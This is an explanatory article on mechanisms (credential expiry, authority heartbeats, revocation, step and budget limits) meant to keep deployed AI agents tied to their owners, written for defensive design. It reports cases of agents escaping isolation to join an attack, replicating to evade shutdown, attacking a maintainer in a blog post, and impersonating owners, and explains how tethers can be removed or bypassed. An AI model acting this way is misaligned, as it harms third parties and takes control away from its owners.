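# Expiry, heartbeat and revocation mechanisms for keeping AI agents tied to their owners

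## What ties a deployed AI agent to an owner

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, run in a program loop so that it can act through tools, accounts and other software. Companies use agents to write code and answer customers, and individuals use them to sort mail, post on social media and shop. Many agents act without a person approving each step, and they can keep running after the person who started them stops paying attention. Engineers and policy researchers have therefore proposed mechanisms, here called tethers, that make an agent's continued operation depend on its owner, the person or organisation answerable for the agent and entitled to stop it. Tethers differ in who must act: expiry ends an agent's authority unless the owner renews it, a heartbeat ends it when a periodic signal stops arriving, and revocation ends it when somebody withdraws it.

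### The parts of a running agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, splits an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model does the planning. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model, which then plans the next step. The scaffold gives the model tools, memory and other services. Whoever runs the harness normally runs the scaffold too, so for questions of ownership the two can be treated as one part, the program loop. To keep running, an agent also needs a computer, money, and credentials that prove to outside services who it is or what it may do.

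The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that training has set. A company that keeps the weights on its own machines sells access through an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. The company identifies each customer by a secret string called an API key. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and alter it.

Different parties hold these parts, and none of them sees the whole. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the user who instructs an agent, the deployer who operates the system, the compute provider who supplies the hardware, and the providers of the tools and services that the agent uses. A deployer can generally see all of the system's outputs, while an email company or a shop sees only the requests it receives. A service that decides whether to accept an agent's credential is called a relying party.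 Authority is just as divided. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the actor that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may be four separate entities.

An imaginary hobbyist builds an agent to find rare concert recordings. It runs on a rented server and calls a commercial model with an API key. It writes to collectors from its own email account and buys digital copies with a payment card that also pays for the server and the model. Every hour, a scheduler on the server starts the agent's program, which sends the model the latest offers and notes from earlier runs. The model returns a proposed action, and the program carries it out. Then the hobbyist loses interest and stops reading the agent's messages. Nothing in the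 hourly cycle requires her to do anything, so the agent keeps writing to strangers and spending her money.

The agent will probably stop eventually, when its payment card expires or the provider retires its model. But nobody chose those dates with the agent in mind, and they could be years away.

The same agent could also run on the hobbyist's own computer, with downloaded weights. Some people already run agents on their own machines. Small (2026), in *Young Founders Are Using AI Agents to Run Their Entire Lives*, describes an 18-year-old whose agent runs around the clock on his laptop and has access to his social media accounts, banking information and calendar. NDTV's *I Love You* describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, as an assistant that people host on their own computer or server. An OpenClaw agent can still call a commercial model, and then the model's provider can cut it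 off. The hobbyist's agent, running on downloaded weights, lacks that link too.

| Part | Rented version: who can cut it off | Home version: who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model provider, by refusing the API key | The owner alone |
| Program loop | The owner; the host, by halting the server | The owner alone |
| Credentials | The owner and each service that issued one | The same |
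| Computer | The owner and the hosting company | The owner alone |
| Money | The owner and the card issuer, for server, model and purchases | The card issuer for purchases; otherwise only the electricity bill matters |

In the home version, the email company and the card issuer are nearly the only outsiders with any control over the agent, and neither can stop the program from running.

### Abandonment, detachment and misbehaviour

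A hobbyist's agent can be abandoned without any attack, when its owner stops attending to it and it keeps running. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) explores an extreme case, in which agents run on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single operator can halt. The owner can die, lose the keys or, if the owner is an organisation, dissolve, and "nothing on the chain marks the transition". An agent that earns its own income keeps paying for its own computing. If it runs out of money it freezes, but anyone can revive it by adding funds to its wallet, even decades later. The paper is speculative design, and the technical standard at its centre is a fiction dated 2035. Its premise has some basis in Spore.fun, which the paper cites, a project launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets and issue digital tokens to fund themselves.

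Nobody seems to have measured well how common abandonment is. The nearest figures come from the security vendor Arrakis Security, reported in Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026). Of the enabled agents that Arrakis examined at its customers, about 76% had not run in 60 days and 44% had not run in 180. Nineteen percent used keys and tokens that never expire. The sample covers only one vendor's clients, and some of the idle agents may have a quarterly job. More importantly, an agent that has not run for six months is dormant, unlike the hobbyist's agent, which was actively sending email. Dormant agents can quickly become active, however. An outsider could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook, a web address that triggers a program without checking who sent the request.

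Silence from an owner is poor evidence of abandonment. Hu and Fangting note that a blockchain cannot distinguish a dead owner from a sleeping one. NDTV relays a story about a man who fell ill and went to bed without telling his two OpenClaw agents. The agents reportedly sent him more than 60 messages each and searched his files for his address. The only source for the story is one social media user.

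Detachment differs because someone, or the agent itself, removes or defeats the tether. A thief might copy the hobbyist's program and keys to another server, or the hobbyist might delete the part of the program that checks for her. Reid and colleagues use the term "rogue replication" for the case where an agent copies itself, secures computing power and evades shutdown, and the copies run on without anyone's authorisation. They place this at the edge of what an organisation deploying agents can address. Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a task, raise a milder version of the problem. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent were lacking, so an owner who stops the agent she knows about may leave others running. Detachment can also be hard to see. In the last stage of Hu and Fangting's scenario, an agent buys identity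 credentials and hires people to stand in for its owner and heir, and every record is in order.

A tether designed for abandonment, which nobody is trying to break, only has to work without the owner's help, while one designed for detachment has to withstand deliberate attempts to break it.

Neither word fits an agent that misbehaves while its owner is present. Help Net Security also summarises an investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. During OpenAI's cyber evaluations, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to run in isolation found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI owned these agents and was running them at the time, so a heartbeat from it would presumably have kept arriving. Revocation could have helped, but only once somebody at OpenAI noticed what the agents were doing.

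Actual cases can be hard to place in these categories. In February 2026, a GitHub account that appeared to be an OpenClaw agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request, and the agent responded with a blog post attacking him. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still active and that nobody had claimed responsibility. At that point, an outsider could not have known whether the agent had an attentive owner, a careless one or none.

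An anonymous operator later came forward. Shambaugh's account, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), describes a setup very like the hobbyist's: a virtual machine, accounts of the agent's own, and models from several providers, so that no one company could see all of its activity. The operator had told the agent to schedule its own reminders for almost everything, and described the supervision as "five to ten word replies". The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared. Nobody has verified the operator's story. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the piece without direction, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that a person was posing as an agent. If the operator's version is true, the owner neglected the agent but could still be reached and had not abandoned it. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent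 down, and its GitHub activity stopped, but this remedy depended on there being an owner to receive the request.

### Four places to attach a tether

The most familiar tie between an agent and its owner is a credential that others check. An API key is a crude credential because possession is enough to use it, as Surapani and colleagues note, so the service cannot tell the intended agent from a thief. An access token is a string that an authorisation service issues to a program, usually for stated purposes and a limited time. The program presents the token with its requests. A digital signature is a value computed from a message with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. A certificate is an issuer's signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party, normally with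 an end date.

Payment networks have begun to build on credentials. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer each recognise that an agent rather than the cardholder made a purchase. The check happens on someone else's computer, so tampering with the agent does not affect it. However, it works only where relying parties check credentials. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent can bypass the official interface and use a website as a person would, and Reid and colleagues add that self-hosted agents have no issuer comparable to a commercial agent platform. The home version of the hobbyist's agent may have only an email password and no agent credential.

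A tether can also be built into the program that runs the agent. Before each run, a few lines in the loop could check whether an end date has passed or look for a recent sign of the owner. This is easy to add and works on any machine. But whoever controls the machine can remove those lines, so the check is much better at stopping an agent that a hobbyist has forgotten than one that a thief has taken.

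A developer could also fine-tune a model to refuse work unless its input includes valid proof of an owner. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour, typically with far fewer examples than the original training took. The model would then require proof on any computer that ran those weights. But anyone who holds open weights can fine-tune them again, which could remove the requirement. Surapani and colleagues are wary of relying on the model even without such tampering. They regard language models as unreliable subjects for authorisation, and want systems to treat a model's output as an input to the authorisation decision rather than as the decision itself.

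That leaves the hardware or the host. A hosting company can switch off a server regardless of what the software on it does, but it needs a reason to look. Chan and colleagues see compute providers as useful overseers of large deployments because those consume noticeable resources. One hobbyist's agent on a cheap server does not. An agent running at home has no hosting company, so only the chip or the machine itself could keep it tied to its owner. Hardware can also weaken the owner's control. Hu and Fangting describe trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor where an agent can generate and keep its own keys, so that even the person who deployed it cannot extract them or sign in its place.

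### What happens when nobody acts

Any mechanism that ties an agent to its owner must be designed to let the agent either continue or stop by default. Most of the hobbyist's arrangements continue, since the server and the API key work until someone cancels them. In their comparison of credentials, Surapani and colleagues rate the revocation of static API keys as "manual, irregular". This default fails when an agent is abandoned, because it depends on someone remembering that the agent exists. The chief executive of Arrakis describes the same problem in companies in Help Net Security: "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it".

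Even an owner who acts may leave some of an agent's access in place. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and entitlements. If an organisation only revokes, the agent's registration and trust relationships may remain as a dormant threat. If the hobbyist cancelled only her API key, the agent could no longer use the model, but the server would still hold a working email password and card number.

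The opposite default is for the agent to stop unless renewed. Suppose the agent runs on a lease, a right that lapses after a fixed term unless its holder renews it, and the hobbyist has to confirm once a month that she still wants the agent. When she loses interest and forgets to confirm, the agent stops without anyone having to notice. However, attentive owners must keep renewing and will sometimes lose a useful agent by oversight. Reid and colleagues observe that credentials that expire quickly and need constant reissue work badly for long-running agents. Letting the agent renew its own lease is convenient but removes the benefit, because an agent that can renew itself with a stored password will again continue unless someone stops it. The operator who had his agent manage its own reminders might well have let it manage its own renewals too.

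A relying party must also decide what to do when the check itself breaks down. Suppose the email company asks an issuer each morning whether the agent's credential is still good, and one morning the issuer's server does not answer. The company can fail closed, refusing the agent until the answer comes, or fail open, letting it carry on. Failing closed means one outage can halt every agent that depends on the issuer, perhaps halfway through a task, including agents whose owners are watching. Failing open lets an abandoned agent run for as long as the outage lasts, and anyone able to interrupt the check can keep an agent running. In the home version, the person at the keyboard controls the network connection, so a fail-open check inside the program gives almost no protection against that person. A relying party can set different rules for different actions. During an outage, for example, it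 could let the agent read new offers but not pay.

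## Expiry: authority that runs out unless renewed

The idea behind the hobbyist's monthly lease comes from file storage. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) addresses how to keep copies of files consistent across a network. A workstation with a local copy of a file doesn't have to contact the central server at every use, but the copy goes out of date when somebody changes the original. The server can prevent this by getting approval from every workstation with a copy before changing the file. But if one of those workstations has crashed, the server will wait indefinitely for its approval.

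A lease puts an end date on a workstation's right to use its copy of a file without checking with the server. In Gray and Cheriton's example, a workstation loads a typesetting program and receives a ten-second lease on the file. Five seconds later, it can run its copy again without contacting the server. After ten seconds, it has to renew the lease first. If somebody installs a new version while the lease is in force, the server asks each leaseholder for approval. If one doesn't answer, perhaps because it has crashed, the server waits until that lease expires and then makes the change. Similarly, an issuer that has lost touch with an agent may be unable to stop it, but knows when the agent's authority will end.

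The server can also end a lease by not renewing it. For program files that many workstations share, Gray and Cheriton suggest that the server periodically extend all the leases in one broadcast and leave out any file that is about to change. The leases on that file then expire without the server having to contact each workstation.

Shorter leases expire sooner but need more renewals. Suppose a workstation reads a file R times per second and each lease lasts t seconds. One renewal then covers 1 + Rt reads, whereas without leases every read needs its own check. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads per second on their system, so a ten-second lease cuts the checking to about a tenth. They calculated that total server traffic would be 27% lower than with no lease, and only 4.5% higher than with a lease that never expired. These figures describe 1980s workstations, but it is probably also true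 of agents that once a credential lasts for many uses, making it last longer saves little.

Leases also depend on clocks. A workstation whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease that the server considers expired, and a server whose clock runs fast may make a change too early. The opposite errors only cause unnecessary renewals. The workstation should therefore stop early by treating a lease of length t as lasting t − d − e, where d is the time the grant took to arrive and e is the largest error expected between the clocks. If the result is zero or less, the lease is worse than having none, because the server still has to wait for it even though the workstation can't use it.

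In this design the workstation checks its own lease. Gray and Cheriton assume that machines may crash or lose messages, but they exclude most kinds of active misbehavior. That assumption is reasonable for an office workstation but poor for a stolen agent, so the relying party should use its own clock to check an agent's end date.

### Access tokens, refresh tokens and certificates

Many online services already issue credentials like this through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without handing over the password. If the hobbyist's email company uses it, her agent gets access as follows:

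1. The hobbyist signs in at the email company and approves the agent's request to read and send her mail.
2. The company's authorisation server gives the agent's program an access token, which might last an hour, and a refresh token, which usually lasts much longer.
3. The program attaches the access token to every request. The mail server refuses the request if the token has expired.
4. When that happens, the program sends the refresh token to the authorisation server and receives a new access token. Sometimes it receives a new refresh token as well. If not, according to the online guide *Refresh Tokens*, the old one continues to work.

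The hobbyist takes part only in step 1. The access token expires after an hour, which limits what a thief can do with a copy. But as long as the refresh token works, the program can get a new access token every hour for years without her.

The standard leaves these lifetimes largely to whoever runs the server. A passage quoted in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2018) recommends, but does not require, that the server state how long an access token lasts, and gives 3,600 seconds as an example. Watson's *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (2026) notes that the standard has no binding rule on whether refresh tokens expire and calls them only "typically long-lasting". This draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, would let servers tell programs about two limits. The first is how long a program can hold a refresh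 token without exchanging it before the token expires. The second is when the user's authorisation ends, after which no token works.

In Watson's example, the timeout is seven days and the user has granted access for ten. If the program exchanges its refresh token on day 2, it has seven days to make the next exchange and eight days of authorisation left. If it makes an exchange on day 7, it has three days left for both, because the timeout may not outlast the authorisation. If it keeps its first refresh token for eight days without exchanging it, it gets an error, even though the user's permission lasts another two days.

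These two limits catch different agents. The seven-day timeout would cut off most of the dormant agents that Arrakis found at its customers, assuming they used such tokens, because they had not run for months. It would never cut off the hobbyist's agent, which runs every hour and exchanges its refresh token long before the deadline. Only the ten-day authorisation would stop that agent, and Watson's draft does not require an authorisation to end, so a server can leave the limit out or set it at ten years.

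With a short-lived certificate, the agent's program generates a pair of keys and sends the public one to an issuer. The issuer confirms the agent's identity and signs a certificate with a start and an end date. When the agent contacts a relying party, that party checks the issuer's signature and the dates, and has the program sign a fresh random number to prove that it holds the secret key. The relying party can do this without connecting to the issuer, which is a large part of the appeal of short lifetimes where online revocation checks are unreliable. The program requests a new certificate before the current one runs out, and the issuer can end the agent's authority by declining the request.

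*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives typical lifetimes of 15 to 60 minutes for OAuth access tokens and 5 to 15 minutes for short-lived certificates. SPIRE, which issues certificates to programs in data centres, typically gives them a lifetime of one hour. All of these credentials expire long before a person would notice a forgotten agent, but expiry does not stop an agent that renews its own credentials.

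### How long a stolen credential works

Suppose a credential has lifetime L and the clocks of the issuer and the relying party differ by at most e. In the worst case, a thief copies the credential at the moment of issue and the relying party's clock is e behind, so the thief can use the credential for L + e. Ignoring clock error, a thief who copies it at a random moment in its life can use it for L/2 on average.

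That average assumes the agent uses every credential to the end. Programs usually renew earlier so they can retry if the issuer is down. An agent that renews after two thirds of L always holds a credential with at least L/3 left, so L/3 is the longest outage it is sure to survive. However, early renewal also gives a thief more time. The credential in use has between L/3 and L left, so someone who steals it at a random moment can use it for 2L/3 on average, unless the issuer cancels each old credential when it grants a new one.

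| | L = 15 minutes | L = 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Longest use by a thief | 15 minutes + e | 24 hours + e |
| Average use, if the agent runs each credential to its end | 7.5 minutes | 12 hours |
| Average use, if the agent renews at two thirds of L | 10 minutes | 16 hours |
| Outage the agent is sure to survive | 5 minutes | 8 hours |
| Effect of a four-hour outage at the issuer | Agent locked out for 3 h 45 min to 3 h 55 min | None |
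| Renewals per day | 144 | 1.5 |

A five-minute clock error matters for a 15-minute credential but makes almost no difference to a 24-hour one. If the relying party's clock is behind, a thief can use the 15-minute credential for up to a third longer. If the clock is ahead, the agent loses its entire five-minute margin.

An agent that renews at two thirds of L needs a lifetime of at least 12 hours to survive every four-hour outage. Renewing sooner allows a shorter lifetime. At a tenth of L, for instance, about four and a half hours is enough, but the agent must renew every 27 minutes. L can never be shorter than the outage, and a relying party that accepts the agent for four hours without contact from the issuer will also accept a thief for four hours. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on the job. The hobbyist's agent can miss an afternoon of record offers without much harm, so a 15-minute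 lifetime would suit it. An agent that watches a factory's alarms might need the full day.

This arithmetic assumes the thief takes one credential and cannot renew it. A thief who also takes the refresh token can obtain new access tokens until the refresh token expires or somebody revokes it, so L should be the lifetime of the refresh token, which may be unlimited. A thief who remains on the agent's server can also keep access after any single credential expires, by copying each new one as it arrives.

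Security guidance that the IETF published in January 2025 recommends binding tokens to the program they were issued to. The authorisation server associates each token with a key, and the program must prove that it holds the key whenever it uses the token. A token copied from a log file is then useless without the key. The guidance also recommends restricting each token to one service, so that a thief with a token for the hobbyist's mail cannot use it at a record shop. Binding fails if the thief also takes the key, which is likely when somebody copies the agent's whole program to another machine. If the key is in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without releasing them, the thief can use the token only while they have access to the module.

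### Who has to renew

To protect against abandonment, an agent must have at least one credential that only a person can renew. The exposure window is then the lifetime of that credential, however short the others are. If the hobbyist has to reapprove her agent's access to her mail every 30 days and loses interest the day after she does, the agent can write to collectors for another 29 days. Cutting the lifetime of its access tokens from an hour to five minutes would not shorten this.

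People find such renewals irritating. Watson expects interruptions to most affect users of background programs, such as calendar or inbox managers, and thinks this may have discouraged services from offering time-limited access. He suggests that a program warn its user before access runs out, or that the service provide a page where users can extend a grant in advance. Either would help an attentive owner without extending an abandoned agent's access.

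A more serious problem is that owners may renew without thinking. In the podcast interview *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, describes people granting an app every permission it requests because they are impatient to see a hamster dance. Owners could easily treat renewal prompts the same way. If the hobbyist had ten agents with four credentials each, all on monthly terms, she would face 40 prompts a month, and her approval would soon mean very little. Reid and colleagues similarly expect human oversight in general to suffer as agent activity grows, because people get fatigued and tend to trust automated systems.

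One way to reduce the number of prompts is to let some kinds of access last longer than others. Watson's draft allows a user to grant a program access to her basic profile indefinitely and to her calendar only briefly, and he suggests separate refresh tokens for financial data and less sensitive information. The hobbyist might reapprove payments every week and mail twice a year. This is sensible, but it is awkward when one refresh token covers several kinds of access. Watson recommends that the server then report the earliest end date, so the program may ask the user to renew permissions that were not about to expire.

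### Authority passed on to sub-agents

An end date on an agent's credentials is of little use if the agent can issue credentials that last longer. Deochake gives a hypothetical example in which a coding assistant starts 50 sub-agents to repair a company's software, each with an access token that lasts an hour, which is an ordinary lifetime. Partway through, the assistant begins to introduce security flaws, and the operator shuts it down. The sub-agents keep publishing faulty code until their tokens expire, up to an hour later.

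*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a rule to stop authority from growing as agents pass it on. Every capability consists of a resource, an operation, a set of conditions and a time-to-live. When one agent delegates a capability to another, the recipient's time-to-live may be shorter than the giver's but never longer:

τ(recipient) ≤ τ(giver)

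The system deletes expired capabilities rather than marking them as expired, and it requires every delegation to have an end date. An attacker who takes over a sub-agent therefore gets only the capabilities that have not expired.

The rule has to limit a sub-agent's authority to the time its parent has left, not to the length of the parent's original grant. Suppose an agent receives one hour of authority at noon and starts a sub-agent at 12:50. If the sub-agent gets a fresh hour, it can act until 13:50, and it could start another sub-agent at 13:40 with an hour of its own. The chain could continue forever, even though no grant is longer than the one before it. If the sub-agent gets only the ten minutes that remain, all authority in the chain expires at 13:00.

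Even with the rule in place, Deochake's sub-agents might have most of an hour left when the operator intervenes. Reid and colleagues want the coordinating agent to pass a shutdown signal to every sub-agent it has started. In case the signal fails, they recommend a limit on how long any agent can persist, so that orphaned agents shut down by themselves. To limit the damage in the meantime, they would also have the platform cap how many sub-agents run at once, how much of its resources they use and how often they can call outside services.

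### Counting actions or money instead of time

An agent can send thousands of requests in fifteen minutes, so its authority could instead expire after a set number of steps. Zittrain called for controls on agents in an *Atlantic* essay in July 2024, and suggested a step limit in the podcast that October. He based the idea on how the internet handles lost data packets. Routers pass packets from one to the next, and a wrongly configured network could send a packet round in circles indefinitely. Each packet therefore carries a time-to-live, which is a count of hops despite its name. Once the packet has made its allotted number of hops, 256 in Zittrain's example, the next router discards it. Zittrain wants an agent to halt after a certain number of steps in the same way, "until it is reanimated through human intervention".

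Suppose the hobbyist's agent has a limit of 500 runs. At one run an hour, it would stop after about three weeks. If a fault made it run every minute, it would stop after 8 hours and 20 minutes, whereas a three-week time limit would let the fault continue for the full period. A time limit works better for slow agents, because an agent that runs once a quarter would take 125 years to use up 500 runs. A designer can avoid both problems by setting both limits and stopping the agent at whichever comes first.

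A step limit also requires someone or something to count the steps. Routers can count a packet's hops because the packet cannot move without them, but an agent's steps pass through no such common point. In the rented version of the hobbyist's agent, the model provider could count requests to the model, but it would not know which of them led to an email or a purchase. The email company could count only emails. In the home version, only the program loop can count every step, and whoever controls the machine can change the loop. If an agent with 500 steps can also start ten sub-agents with 500 steps each, the limit becomes 5,500, so a sub-agent's allowance should come out of its parent's.

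Zittrain would also have each agent carry a visible label stating its allowance, much as a packet does. A service could then question why an agent needed a million steps, and turn away agents with implausibly large allowances, provided it could trust the label.

Money is the oldest limit of this kind. Zittrain compares subscriptions to a machine that stops unless somebody keeps putting in quarters. Each payment gives the owner a chance to reconsider and leaves a record of who paid. But paying in advance removes that regular check. Zittrain points out that people can already reserve a web address for ten years and could buy ten years of computing the same way. He also imagines somebody paying $500 for an agent to torment a person online and then forgetting the grudge. A strict $500 limit would protect the payer's bank account but do little for the victim, because messages cost little to send.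 Spending limits work better against agents that do harm through what they buy.

A budget also counts as expiry only if the owner has to renew it when it runs out. If the hobbyist gives her agent a card with a $50 monthly limit, the agent can spend again on the first of each month, even if she has forgotten about it. If she gives it a single $50 allowance, it has to stop buying when the money is gone until she adds more.

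Whatever the unit, the limit should not depend on the model's own ability to track it. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents could work for a requested length of time, using 222 tasks that included coding, computer use and automated research. A run counted as on time if it came within 5% of the request. OpenAI's Astra kept to the time well and Anthropic's Fable did not. But in 14 of 158 runs that the researchers reviewed and could classify, Astra had put itself to sleep after apparently finishing the task. The benchmark tests whether agents can fill a period, which is not the same as respecting a deadline, so it is only indirect evidence. Still, a timer in the program loop or an end date on a credential will work with either model.

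### What expiry leaves running

When a credential expires, a relying party starts refusing the agent's requests, but the agent's program keeps running. In the rented version, the scheduler would still start the hobbyist's agent every hour after its access to her mail had lapsed, and the agent would keep paying for the model and the server. The refusals might begin when it is halfway through a purchase, which raises the question of what it should do next.

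When one credential expires, the agent keeps its others, just as it does when one is cancelled. After the hobbyist's access token for mail runs out, the agent can still buy from shops with her stored card details. A time limit on the agent itself, of the kind Reid and colleagues recommend, would avoid this by shutting down the program along with everything it holds. But a platform or host has to enforce that limit, and the home version has neither.

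The home version can do a lot without credentials. Running on downloaded weights, it can read public web pages, fill in forms that require no account, and work through any mail it saved while it still had access. It can also wait, and if somebody later gives it a new password, it can resume from the notes of its earlier runs.

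## Heartbeats: stopping when contact is lost

A lease ends on a date set in advance, whatever happens to the owner in the meantime. A heartbeat lets an agent stop when contact is lost. It is a periodic signal, and if none arrives within a set time, called the timeout, the receiver treats contact as lost. Suppose the hobbyist's home computer sends her agent a signal every minute, and the agent stops after five minutes without one. Switching off the computer would then stop the agent within five minutes, even if its credentials had weeks left.

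Engineers used this idea long before there were AI agents. A watchdog timer is a countdown, often in a separate circuit, that a working program has to keep resetting. If the program hangs, the countdown reaches zero and the timer usually restarts the machine. Restarting helps a frozen router, but it would set an abandoned agent running again, so a watchdog that ties an agent to its owner has to leave the agent off. It also has to stop everything the agent started. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, found that Claude and Gemini coding agents left background processes behind.

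A dead man's switch depends on a person. For example, a train driver holds down a pedal, and the brakes come on if the driver lets go. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for AI kill switches, groups such controls with emergency-stop buttons because in both cases the ability to stop a process lies outside the process. A check inside the agent's own program loop lacks this property.

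### Which way the signal travels

Many heartbeats go from the agent to its owner and serve only for monitoring. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) propose that agents report to a status server and declare how often they will send heartbeats. The server marks an agent as unreachable when its heartbeats stop, since a crashed agent cannot report its own crash. It can also mark an agent as stalled if heartbeats arrive but the work has stopped progressing. This helps owners who check these statuses, but if an owner has lost interest, the agent keeps running.

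The owner sends an authority heartbeat to the agent or to the relying parties, and the agent loses its authority when the signal stops. A network failure therefore stops the agent, whereas with a monitoring heartbeat the agent would carry on and the owner would get an alarm.

Some agent programs use "heartbeat" to mean nearly the opposite. In OpenClaw's documentation, a heartbeat is a scheduled run, every 30 minutes by default, in which the program sends the model a standing prompt to follow a checklist, as though the user had typed it. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed phrase that the program discards. An agent on the default schedule therefore runs 48 times a day without anyone doing anything, and by default the program does not send the results to the owner's messaging apps. The owner may also not know what the agent has read. According to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!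 Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), material from a background run can enter the agent's ongoing conversation and influence its later behaviour.

Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar feature in Hermes, an agent program. If Hermes restarts while serving a messaging app, it resumes any active heartbeats without a new message from a person. *CORAL* (2026), a system in which several agents work on open-ended problems, uses heartbeats to make agents pause and reflect, and the agents can reschedule or remove them. Like the hourly scheduler on the hobbyist's server, these heartbeats keep an agent working after its owner has left, so an agent can have a heartbeat without any tether to its owner.

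### Why silence is ambiguous

An authority heartbeat can stop because the owner has died or lost interest, but also because her computer has crashed, her network is down or the program that sends the signal has a bug. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw agents around the clock for two weeks and found that scheduled tasks frequently failed to start, although an update during the study fixed part of the problem. If an owner's computer had used that scheduler to send authority heartbeats, missed heartbeats would have stopped healthy agents.

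Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, studied how to detect crashed processes in a network of computers. If there is no limit on how long a message or a step of computation can take, nobody can tell whether a silent process has crashed or is only "very slow". They therefore accepted some mistakes and described which ones matter. Their failure detector is a component that lists the processes it currently suspects of having crashed. It is complete if it eventually suspects every process that has crashed, and accurate to the extent that it does not suspect healthy ones. A useful detector needs both properties, because it could be complete just by always suspecting every process, or accurate just by never suspecting any.

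Shortening a tether's timeout stops orphaned agents sooner, but it also stops more healthy agents whose signals are merely late. The timeout is harder to choose when the signal has to come from a person, because an owner who still wants her agent might take a month to reply.

Chandra and Toueg describe a failure detector in which each process regularly sends an "is-alive" message to the others. If a process receives one from a process it had suspected of having failed, it stops suspecting it and waits longer next time. If delays have an upper limit, the timeout eventually exceeds it and the false suspicions end. This works well for monitoring but would be a poor rule for a tether. If the hobbyist's agent had a one-week timeout that grew by a week after every late reply, ten late replies over several years would let it run for eleven weeks after she abandoned it. Anyone able to delay her replies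 could also lengthen the timeout on purpose.

The harm from a false suspicion depends on what the system does to the suspected process. In Chandra and Toueg's approach, suspicion is only a hint, so the process keeps working and a false suspicion can at worst delay the application. The Isis system forced a wrongly suspected process to crash, so that the suspicion became true. Isis therefore needed timeouts close to the longest delay it might encounter, whereas a system that uses hints can set them close to the average delay.

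Most tethers resemble Isis in this respect, because they stop the agent on suspicion alone. A gentler design could treat the first missed heartbeat as weak evidence. For example, a relying party might suspend the agent's payments after one missed heartbeat and refuse all its requests after three.

### Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials

The most detailed proposal for authority heartbeats between agents is Deochake's, a single-author preprint from May 2026. It addresses the sub-agents that carry on after an operator has shut down the agent that started them. The parent agent sends out heartbeats, and its sub-agents, or children, must include a recent one whenever they prove their identity to a relying party. The protocol works as follows:

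1. **Key derivation.** The parent has a secret identity key. From this it computes a separate pair of keys that it uses only for heartbeats, and another secret for creating its children's keys. The child's credential contains a fingerprint computed from the parent's public heartbeat key and the child's identifier, which ties the child to that parent.
2. **Signed heartbeat.** The protocol divides time into numbered intervals, and Deochake recommends ten seconds for each. In every interval, the parent signs a value computed from its public heartbeat key and the interval's number. It sends the result, about 168 bytes, to its children.
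3. **Child's proof.** When a child contacts a relying party, the relying party sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with the interval's number and the parent's signature.
4. **Local check.** The relying party compares the heartbeat's age with its own clock and rejects the request if the heartbeat is too old. It then checks the parent's signature, the fingerprint and the child's signature. It needs only a stored copy of the parent's public heartbeat key and does not have to contact anyone.

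The operator stops the children by stopping the parent. Their last heartbeat soon becomes too old to use, so no shutdown message has to reach them. Deochake also suggests that a parent could cut off one child by not sending it heartbeats. This looks weaker, because every child receives the same heartbeat and an excluded child could get a copy from a sibling.

Let W be the greatest age at which a relying party accepts a heartbeat, Δ the interval between heartbeats and ε the largest clock error. The exposure window is then at most

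W + Δ + ε

With W = 30 seconds and Δ = 10 seconds, the relying party accepts the heartbeat for the interval starting at 12:00:00 until 12:00:40. If the parent stops immediately after sending it, the children can act for another 40 seconds. If the parent stops just before the next heartbeat is due at 12:00:10, the children can act for another 30 seconds. A relying party whose clock is one second slow adds one second to either figure.

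Deochake measured 39.2 seconds with these settings and compares the 40-second limit with a token that lasts an hour, which is 90 times longer. A five-minute certificate lasts only 7.5 times longer than the limit. In a test with a chain of three agents and an 8-second limit, the relying party refused the last agent after 8.16 seconds. The preprint counts this as a pass, and the excess may just be measurement delay.

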